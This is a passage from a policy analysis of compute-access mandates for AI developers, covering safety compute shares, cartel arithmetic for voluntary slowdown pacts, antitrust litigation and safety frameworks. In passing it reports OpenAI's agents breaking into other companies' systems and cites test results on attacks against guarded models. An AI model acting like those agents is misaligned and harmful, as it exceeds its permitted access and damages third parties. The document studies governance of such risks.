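Dominance also has drawbacks that the calculation doesn't include. One company could charge what it liked for the most capable AI and decide who could use it. If its safety methods had a flaw, no equally capable competitor would be trying different ones. A subsidy meant to end competition would be close to the clearest possible example of the concentration of power that Sastry and colleagues warned about. The calculation's result is more useful as a warning about half-measures than as a policy recommendation.

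*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady speed. Even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, it can remain an equilibrium for both to always race at full speed. If cheap compute doubled the pace of safety research, the firms could still keep racing because each expected the other to.

### How well safety work scales with compute

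Claim 1 would settle the matter if somebody could measure α, β and θ. Jensen and colleagues had little evidence on safety when they wrote. They cite experiments from 2021 and 2022 in which results on some safety benchmarks improved steadily with compute. In one of these, language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. That is mildly encouraging, but the models were much weaker than current ones. They also mostly answered questions, and a model that gives harmless answers may still misbehave when it works alone for a day.

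Better data on performance are now available. Kaplan (2026) published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI had published its own curve in November. Both charts plot loss against time, so estimating β from them also requires knowing how much compute each model used. They also leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach models to write code and to behave honestly and harmlessly. Much of the work that belongs under α happens in that stage.

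Compute can also help protect a finished model while it is running, and *Saffron-1* (2025) compares ways to use it for this. In the simplest, the model writes several answers, and a second model scores them and picks the safest. More advanced methods score partial answers and search among possible continuations. With about 90 trillion calculations, the simple method still let roughly 50% of attacks through, compared with 70% and 80% for two advanced ones. The advanced methods use much of their compute on scoring, and they do worse here even though they help with reasoning problems.

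On that evidence, α has no single value. Two developers that get the same discount and spend it all on safety could get very different results. Some safety gains also need little compute. Geodesic Research improved models' behaviour by adding positive stories about AI to their training data, and writing such stories takes almost no compute.

Cheaper compute most clearly benefits testing. Many models perform better when they can use more compute on each task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that if a model's results are still improving at the end of the tested range, the test has captured only part of what the model can do. A developer that stops there to save money could miss a dangerous capability. Longer runs don't always improve results and sometimes worsen them, but a tester has to pay for the longer runs to find out.

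The same price cut would also help attackers. If compute costs half as much, an attacker with a fixed budget can run a model for twice as long, so testers have to cover a wider range of attacks to be equally sure. Whether safety improves depends on whether testers or attackers make more use of the discount. A mandate that lowered prices only for training clusters would avoid part of this problem, but it would also help testing less.

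### What developers do with the compute they have

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is one of the few published figures on how much compute goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented it as part of a set of measures that outsiders could use to follow AI development. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the figure doesn't measure its total effort on safety, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

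Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adds that the 6% is based on best-effort labels for a single week. Gan also calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If a mandate got Anthropic another 100,000 chips, and it put 73,000 of them into research and 6% of those into safety, safety researchers would get about 4,400 chips and capability researchers most of the rest.

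That is only a guess, because a developer may not divide new chips the way it divides its existing ones. A developer that already has enough compute for its safety experiments would use the new chips for something else, while one that has been postponing tests might use them all for testing. Earlier figures were higher. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the alignment of superintelligent AI, and in 2024 a group of prominent researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Neither figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, since OpenAI's pledge covered a much smaller stock of chips and the researchers' proposal concerned money.

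Gan's model shows how much depends on the missing measurements. Gan assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on it. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% then speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. In this baseline, only the share of compute matters, not the amount. A price cut that left the shares unchanged would therefore speed up capability research without increasing the monthly gain in safety knowledge.

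If the amount of safety compute matters instead, growth in compute reduces the risk, and the chance of catastrophe at full speed in Gan's scenario falls from 75% to 59%. The scenario's starting risk is only assumed, but the 16-point difference indicates that little can be concluded about prices before measuring how safety work scales.

In Gan's model of competing labs, if a regulator required each of three labs to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Cheaper compute alone wouldn't produce this large drop, since the labs in the model make the change only because they are forced to. The calculation counts only the labs' own interests, so it doesn't show whether the requirement would be worth its cost to customers.

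In the allocation model, early safety spending also helps more than later spending, because the knowledge it produces reduces every later danger. If customers give up the same total value of service, spending more on safety at the start and less later cuts the risk to about 51%, compared with 58% for a constant share. Cheap compute that arrives after two years of litigation would miss the most useful period.

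Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies shift compute directly from capability research to customers and safety, an approach that does not rely on price. In their illustrative company, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Other research and the safeguards that screen the model's inputs and outputs each rise from 4% to 11%. A subsidy leaves the split to the developer, so a legislator who cares mainly about the split has reason to regulate it directly.

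Either approach needs someone to check companies' compute accounts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. Deciding what counts as safety is difficult because training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and a better product.

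Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability work, so that companies couldn't escape a limit by renaming their projects. That would understate the safety share, but a regulator could still track changes in it if the definition stayed the same. Gan's results suggest that the overlap between safety and capability work deserves attention first. Under a fixed rule for dividing compute, not knowing whether safety work also advances capability added up to 5.9 percentage points of risk, and learning how productive the safety work was did not reduce that added risk.

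Even without a mandate, compute prices change enough to test how they affect safety effort. The rent for an H100 rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. An auditor could compare developers that had to renew contracts during those months with developers whose prices were fixed until later, if both groups kept records of their safety compute and testing hours. Anthropic's published figure can't be used for this comparison because it covers one week in July, after the rise.

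## Judging the effect on agreements to slow down

The race models assume that each developer chooses its safety effort alone, but in 2026 the leading developers began to talk about slowing down together. A mandate that brought in new developers would make an agreement to do so harder to reach and keep, because more companies would have to join and more might cheat.

### The cartel condition

Economists know this problem from cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. Suppose n equal companies share a total profit of 100 a year while they all charge the agreed price, so each earns 100/n. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole 100 for a year. In the textbook version, the others then find out, and they all compete so hard that no company makes a profit again.

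Let δ be the value a company puts on next year's profit as a fraction of this year's. Keeping the agreement is worth 100/n every year, which adds up to (100/n)/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 100, once. The agreement holds if:

(100/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Four companies can sustain the agreement if δ is at least 0.75, but ten need it to be at least 0.9. With more members, each has a smaller share to lose by cheating and more to take from the others. The minimum is 0.8 for today's five leading developers, and a sixth would raise it to 0.83.

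The "year" in this argument stands for the time the other companies take to notice cheating. If companies value each month's profit at 2% less than the previous month's (an invented rate), the condition gives the longest time cheating can go undetected without becoming profitable.

| Companies | Minimum δ | Longest safe delay in detecting a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 34 months |
| 4 | 0.75 | 14 months |
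| 5 | 0.80 | 11 months |
| 6 | 0.83 | 9 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 5 months |

On these numbers, a sixth developer would reduce the agreement's slack by two months. If inspectors caught cheating within three months, the agreement could hold even with ten companies, so the speed of inspection may matter more than the number of members.

### How an AI race differs from price-fixing

A breach of an agreement to slow down can be harder to detect than a breach of a price-fixing agreement. A developer can train a stronger model and use it only inside the company, where rivals would not see it, whereas cartel members usually soon learn of a price cut because customers can see the price.

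Cartels also depend on their members expecting future profits. Suppose δ is 0.95, but there is a 20% chance each year that the race ends for good, leaving no profits to share. Next year's profit is then worth only 0.76 times as much as this year's, which is enough to sustain a cartel of four companies but not five. If a company cheated and used its secret model to build a much better one, the others might never be able to retaliate.

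Other differences help an agreement. A company that secretly cuts its prices harms its rivals, whereas a developer that secretly races may cause a disaster that also harms itself. If developers fear a disaster enough, each would rather slow down as long as the others do. Axios may therefore have been too pessimistic in describing the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by cheating, whatever the others do. Developers would still have to trust one another, which is harder when there are more of them. If a developer is 90% sure of each rival, independently, it can be 66% sure that four rivals will all slow down, but only 59% sure that five will.

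The textbook model also assumes identical companies, whereas AI developers differ. An agreement that slowed every developer equally would preserve their current ranking, which would suit the leader. A start-up that had just leased its first cluster would be agreeing to stay behind, so it would probably want something in return, such as permission to catch up first.

### From a staff petition to a lawsuit

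"Pacing the Frontier", the July petition in which AI company employees complained of competitive pressure, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down later. The signatories did not want any company to slow down yet, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. More than 1,300 employees had signed by 4 August, according to *STATEMENT* by Gottheimer (2026), a New Jersey congressman who supported them.

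The petition followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Nolan reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone. But Axios reports that Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. A company can evidently pause briefly after an accident without an agreement, but this doesn't show that it would accept a long pause that gives up a lead.

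Amodei went further over the weekend of 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could cause catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and proposed three steps:

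1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second would be "legally challenging" in some forms and would need government support. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Governments would have to permit the talks but not take part in them.

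Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI's parent company, posted "Dario is right". The blog post *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too, though it dismisses the whole idea as a moat to protect incumbents. They agreed quickly, but none of them had yet said how fast frontier development should go.

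Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial racing was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, which gave it a motive to lock in its lead. Still, it would be odd to dismiss a company's warning because the company had succeeded.

The talks had started before the essay. Two days after it appeared, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

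On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They allege in Buist v. Anthropic that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want a jury trial, an injunction and three times their losses. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

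The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other leaders' replies as acceptance and Lehane's remark as confirmation. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they needed one. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

This is a clever way to plead the case, but two chief executives who say publicly that slowing down would be wise have not necessarily agreed to do it, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Subscribers would also have to show that they got worse models than they otherwise would have, in a year when models improved very fast. Even a weak suit can deter companies, though, and this one was filed within a week of the essay.

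### Moat-digging and a proposed limit

Eleven days after the suit, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a milder agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page, "morally binding" pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and only a vague mention of future laws. Basu sums up the terms as the companies pressing ahead and policing themselves. The companies agreed easily, presumably because the accord did not require any of them to slow down.

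The administration was much less friendly to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by early October the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration had called the request "moat-digging". Amodei had asked for something narrow in September. A waiver for conversations is very different from an exemption for a slowdown, and people on both sides have tended to argue about whichever is easier to defend or attack.

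In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would move over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

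Their suggested measure, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity. It is the pretraining loss in Anthropic's curve expressed on a different scale. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

Kaplan published that curve on 4 December as part of Anthropic's reply and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. These objections are serious for any agreement, and more so for one with many members. A newcomer with a modest cluster could keep its perplexity above the limit, use its remaining compute for reinforcement learning and get a more capable agent than the limit was meant to allow.

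### Do developers need an exemption?

Antimonopoly writers see the request for an antitrust exemption as a way to suppress competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and argues that companies can structure safety talks without an exemption until Washington has better leadership. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson reached a similar view from the political right. Giving his personal opinion, he said that companies asking for regulation were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that he was "deeply suspicious" when they also asked for an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

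Combining regulation with an exemption is a reasonable concern, because regulation can raise a newcomer's costs and an exemption would let incumbents stop competing with each other. A coordinated slowdown would also save each incumbent a great deal of money on training, so a cartel would benefit from it even if it made no one safer.

Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) didn't want an exemption either. The Chamber, a business lobby, published seven answers, too few to be much of a survey. The most common view was that existing law could deal with genuine safety work but that official guidance would help. Several respondents suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards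 in the name of safety.

Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. Miller points to several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. Enforcers may be open to this. A senior American official said in September that they needed to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

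How much room antitrust law leaves for an agreement depends on what the companies agree to do. Under the usual approach, the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Shared test methods, incident reports and common access for evaluators should fare reasonably well, since each company could still develop AI as fast as it likes. An agreed limit on the pace of development is much harder to defend. One of the Chamber's respondents cited the Professional Engineers case of 1978, in which an engineers' society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar one.

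So existing law permits most readily the kinds of cooperation that don't slow anyone down. Guidance can't entirely fix this, because a business review letter states only what the Justice Department intends to do and doesn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the consumers in Buist, from suing. Hanley and Rao's claim that safety talks need no exemption is compatible with Amodei's claim that a voluntary speed limit would need one.

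The EU offers less help than the US. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour since then for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. A company that relied on an American waiver might still have to defend the same agreement in the EU.

### What a mandate would add

A mandate would probably add at most one frontier developer, which would make little difference to the cartel condition. An agreement already faces much larger problems. Lehane named only three companies as working together, so Meta and SpaceXAI, the other two of the five leading American developers, may not have been involved.

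Chinese developers are further outside. Suppose the American leaders halved their speed and Moonshot, about three months behind them, kept its present pace. Moonshot would catch up after six months, and the leaders would have given up three months of progress. If they slowed by only a quarter, Moonshot would need a year to catch up, but they would still have given up three months. However much the leaders slow down, the time they can gain before an outsider catches up equals their initial lead.

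Three months is far less than the year or two that Amodei wants. The six- to seven-month gap in cybersecurity would allow more time, but still not enough. This calculation is slightly too pessimistic, because followers learn from the leaders' models and may slow down when the leaders do. American restrictions on remote access to chips may also slow Moonshot. Amodei's plan relies on keeping export controls while pursuing coordination with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

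By the same arithmetic, a start-up that refused to join and was five months behind would change nothing, since Moonshot would catch up first. One that was a month behind would cut the time gained from three months to one. A mandate therefore threatens a voluntary slowdown mainly if it produces a developer that is very good and unwilling to sign, which is unlikely but not absurd. A slowdown also makes catching up easier, because the leaders would barely advance while the law helped their challenger get chips.

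A government rule avoids much of the difficulty that a new company adds to a voluntary agreement. If the law sets the limit and the penalty, developers comply to avoid the penalty, so they don't need to trust one another. With official evaluators, adding a sixth company raises the number of inspection teams needed from five to six, whereas if the companies had to check each other, it would raise the number of separate checks from 20 to 30.

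The US government has already shown that it can hold back releases without the companies' consent. Nolan reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These decisions followed few published rules, and they restricted access to finished models rather than training. A speed limit on AI development would be harder to enforce. An American limit would bind any American start-up that a compute mandate helped, but it wouldn't bind Moonshot.

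An access mandate might even make a speed limit easier to defend. Ferguson's complaint is that regulation and an exemption together would shut out challengers, and a right to lease a cluster would remove one of the barriers. That works only if the limit leaves newcomers room to advance. If the rule let every developer improve by the same amount each year, a start-up in sixth place would stay there no matter how many chips it could lease. A ceiling of the kind Altman and Brockman proposed would let it catch up to the ceiling. But six developers might then gather just below the ceiling, ready to advance quickly when it rose, and the race models give reasons to fear a race in which developers are close together.

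Whether a legislator should worry about any of this depends first on whether Congress or the companies would arrange the slowdown. If Congress takes up something like Amodei's five principles, the number of developers is mostly an administrative matter. If the companies have to arrange a slowdown themselves, the ruling in Buist will matter a good deal, especially if the judge decides whether public statements like these can amount to an agreement.

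Embedded evaluators could supply two of the missing facts. They could report how long they take to notice an undisclosed training run, and those figures could replace the invented delays in the table. They could also establish whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have slowed down since September. If the companies have, a voluntary agreement can survive without an exemption, and an extra developer could put an existing slowdown at risk. If they haven't, there is no slowdown yet for a mandate to disrupt. For the newcomer, the simplest test is to ask the start-ups most likely to claim a large cluster, before they get the right to lease one, whether they would accept the same limit as the leaders.

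## Judging whether safety practices would spread to new developers

A start-up that agreed to limit its pace of development would still have to test its models, guard them against theft and decide when not to release one. Established developers have published methods for all of this, and supporters of an access mandate can reasonably hope that newcomers would adopt them when they get access to chips. Renting a cluster does bring some safety practices with it, but mostly not the most important ones, because a company that leases out chips can't see whether a customer tests its models.

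### What comes with the chips

Security practices would spread most easily, because a cloud company guards its buildings, runs firewalls and keeps its hardware up to date for all its customers. A start-up would get these protections on its first day. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, think that a careful customer of a careful provider is probably safe from most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not from hackers backed by a government. The customer also has to do its share, such as training staff and controlling who can open which files, so a start-up with careless employees could still have its model stolen.

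A lease can also contain safety rules. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers write such rules into their terms of service, so a provider could require the start-up to publish a safety framework or report serious incidents. But the provider has the most power over the start-up when the lease is signed, and at that point the start-up has no model to test and can only promise to test one later. By the time it has a model, its four-month lease is nearly over, and it can take the weights to another cloud. A data portability rule would make that move easier.

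Newcomers can copy the leaders' tests or hire the same outside testers more cheaply than they can develop their own tests. But they would also copy some weak practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June, reports that almost none of the companies gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay their outside testers. None of the nine had run a controlled experiment on whether its flagship model helps people cause serious harm.

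Know-your-customer checks and safety laws are the remaining routes. The checks come from banking, where they help to catch money launderers. Heim and colleagues would consider applying the banks' stricter version, which can include commissioning a report on who owns the customer, to the few customers that want a frontier-sized cluster. That would help to keep out criminals and sanctioned companies, but it wouldn't reveal much about whether a respectable start-up planned to skip safety tests.

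### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers can help regulate AI by securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. Suppose developers had to notify the government before any very large training run. A start-up's compute provider would protect the cluster and record how many chips the start-up used and for how long. It would then check these records against what the start-up had declared. If the start-up had given no notice, the provider could withhold the chips.

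This would spare regulators a lot of work, since a few providers serve many developers. How well it would work depends on what providers can learn without reading their customers' code and data.

| What a provider might want to know | What it can look at | Whether it can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Identity documents, payment details, internet addresses | Usually, though customers can fake some of this |
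| Whether the customer is training a large model | Number of chips, power use, network traffic | Probably |
| How much compute the training used | Billing records, measurements of chip activity | Yes, roughly |
| What data the model learned from | The customer's code and data | No |
| Whether the customer ran a safety test | The customer's code and data | No |

Large training runs are fairly easy to recognise from outside. In 2024 they typically used tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified AI jobs with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that real data centres are messier and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs and ten were frontier training runs (invented figures), software with a 5% error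 rate would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 50 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false.

An access mandate makes new developers easier to identify, because they have to ask a provider for their clusters. Very few customers want 100,000 chips, so the provider can ask each of them what the chips are for. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could train its model in stages at several providers. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer could train as well as how much compute it used in total.

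The last row of the table matters most for safety practice. Reading a customer's code would settle the matter, but no developer would let a competitor do that. Confidential computing might eventually help. Some AI chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that could let a developer prove it ran a particular test, and got a particular result, without revealing the model. Nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose when Heim and colleagues wrote. Even with a perfect proof, the developer could still ignore the test result.

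Providers' own interests could also distort their reporting. When a provider owns or closely partners with a developer, Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", and they call for outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. Their proposal would also cover companies that supply their own compute, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. An access mandate might create the opposite problem by making providers too eager to report competitors they are forced to serve.

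### Grounds for refusing a customer

Today a provider can refuse to serve a start-up it thinks is reckless. Under a duty to serve, it would need a legally valid reason to refuse, and a general suspicion of carelessness probably wouldn't be enough.

The loss might be small in practice, because providers don't seem to use this discretion for safety. No provider has publicly turned down a frontier developer over its safety testing. Meta reportedly declined to lease compute to Anthropic, which ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. xAI, which got a failing grade in the same index, trained Grok on its own cluster, so it didn't need a provider's approval.

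Wide discretion would also be easy to abuse. A provider with its own laboratory could call any rival unsafe, and the claim would be hard to disprove in court. The law therefore needs a short list of factual grounds for refusal. A provider could refuse a customer that hid its identity, had not notified the government of a large run, had not published a legally required framework, or had lost an official licence. Heim and colleagues compare providers with airlines, which must check passengers' identities and deny boarding for specified violations.

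A bad safety framework is harder to deal with than a missing one because someone has to judge its quality. An official evaluator is better suited to that than a competing provider, which would then only have to check that the start-up had the evaluator's approval. The start-up would also need a quick appeal, because a mistaken refusal that takes three months to overturn does as much damage as a malicious one. During the appeal, the provider could limit the number of chips instead of cutting the start-up off.

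The Vanderbilt bill pairs its neutrality rules with customer checks, but the checks have little to do with safety. Section 203 would give the Commerce Department 90 days to finalise a rule, first proposed in January 2024, that makes cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department would have to remove the parts that would have made providers report foreign customers' frontier training runs, which came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. *How to Regulate the Cloud* cites civil society groups that thought this reporting didn't reflect proven risks and wouldn't be workable.

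The only remaining check is on who foreign customers are. It does not cover what they train, and it does not apply to American customers, so an American start-up that planned to release an untested model would not be screened out.

The bill's restriction on using customers' non-public information might even discourage providers from looking for undeclared training runs. If a provider found one through power and traffic records and refused to renew the lease, the start-up could argue that the provider had broken this rule. A court might well disagree, but a provider facing triple damages has little reason to risk the lawsuit.

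The bill would let cautious providers include safety rules in their published policies on denying service. A rule such as "no frontier training without a published safety framework" would probably survive a challenge if the provider applied it to everyone, including its own partners. Structural separation would also remove much of the motive for the collusion that worries Heim and colleagues. But the bill would not require safety rules, so a provider that didn't want to question its best customers about safety could leave them out.

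### Which developers have safety frameworks

Five of the nine companies in the index have published a safety framework. The split follows their rank closely.

| Group | Companies | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 of 3 | B−, C+, C |
| Second-rank American developers | Meta, xAI | 2 of 2 | C−, D |
| Developers best known for open-weight models | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0 of 4 | D−, D−, F, F |

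The four companies without frameworks had all signed general safety commitments, which earned them a little credit. The three Chinese companies signed a Chinese set, and the French company Mistral signed the international set from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. One reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". The index leaves out Moonshot and Amazon, whose open-weight models led the field in December, so the last row doesn't count every open-weight developer.

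A developer can release a model's weights and still have a framework. Meta's, for example, covers open release as one of several ways to deploy a model. Location may matter more, since every American company on the list has a framework and no Chinese or European company does.

Company age is the most worrying pattern for an access mandate. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, which all started in 2023, are the youngest companies in the index and the only three with failing grades overall. They come from three different continents, so one country's rules can't explain their grades. xAI and DeepSeek haven't improved since the previous edition, when both had a D, and Mistral is new to the list.

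Three companies are a small sample, and the institute isn't neutral. It campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. But whether a company has published a framework doesn't depend on the institute's views, and only one of the three newcomers had done so about three years after starting. A legislator who expects future newcomers to copy the leaders' safety practices should explain why they would behave differently from these three.

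xAI is the closest match for the developer that a mandate might produce. It had plenty of money, built a large cluster quickly and reached the frontier within about two years. Its framework names risks and sets thresholds, including a non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. However, the reviewers found that no procedure connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

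### Publishing a framework and following it

xAI scored lower overall than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework at all. Publishing one is cheap, and counting frameworks would make a mandate look more successful than it was.

The leading developers' own frameworks leave them a lot of discretion. OpenAI's leadership can override the internal group that advises it on safety. The Future of Life Institute couldn't establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. According to the institute, OpenAI said that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. A model that employees use widely could do harm before the testers report.

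Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky system without similar safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

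These clauses link entry to safety in a way that the race models don't include. If a mandate helped a careless developer reach the frontier, established companies could use these clauses as an excuse to relax their own rules after its first release. A single careless newcomer could weaken safety practices at established companies this way even if it never threatened to overtake any of them.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its framework. The institute relied mostly on public documents and answers from the companies, and says it must assume official reports are truthful. Employees are better placed to notice a skipped test, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and the reviewers thought OpenAI's record fell short of its policy. Employees would probably find it even harder to complain at a start-up with a few dozen researchers and one very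 large lease.

### What the law would require of a newcomer

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A "large frontier developer" has to publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk.

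California's law SB 53, as enacted in 2025, treats a company as a frontier developer once it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A frontier developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ calculations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days, or roughly 130 million chip-hours. The start-up's lease covers 288 million, so it would easily meet the law's compute test, but with no revenue it would fail the revenue test. It would have to publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. The law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

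This was deliberate. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described the new duty as one for "the largest AI companies". Revenue is a sensible measure for protecting small businesses from paperwork but a poor measure of danger, and a company that can spend $720 million on one lease can afford to write a safety framework.

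The exemption matters less if established firms claim the compute. Companies such as Sky and O2 led unbundling in Britain, and a firm of that size would pass both tests as soon as it trained a frontier model. A start-up owned by a large company would too, because its affiliates' revenue counts.

The EU's rules can apply to smaller developers than California's. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Act's duties are mandatory, and companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to model the risks with methods at least as good as the state of the art, set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, and explain how these guide their decisions.

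The table applies both compute tests to some likely users of public or mandated compute, using Heim and colleagues' estimate to convert calculations into chip-hours.

| Developer | Chip-hours | EU line (about 13 million) | California's compute line (about 130 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | about 5 million | Below | Below |
| Sarvam (India), if it used its whole allocation for one model | up to 17.5 million | Just above | Below |
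| A start-up using SpaceX's 50,000 older chips for four months | 144 million | Above | Just above |
| The start-up with 100,000 chips | 288 million | Above | Above |

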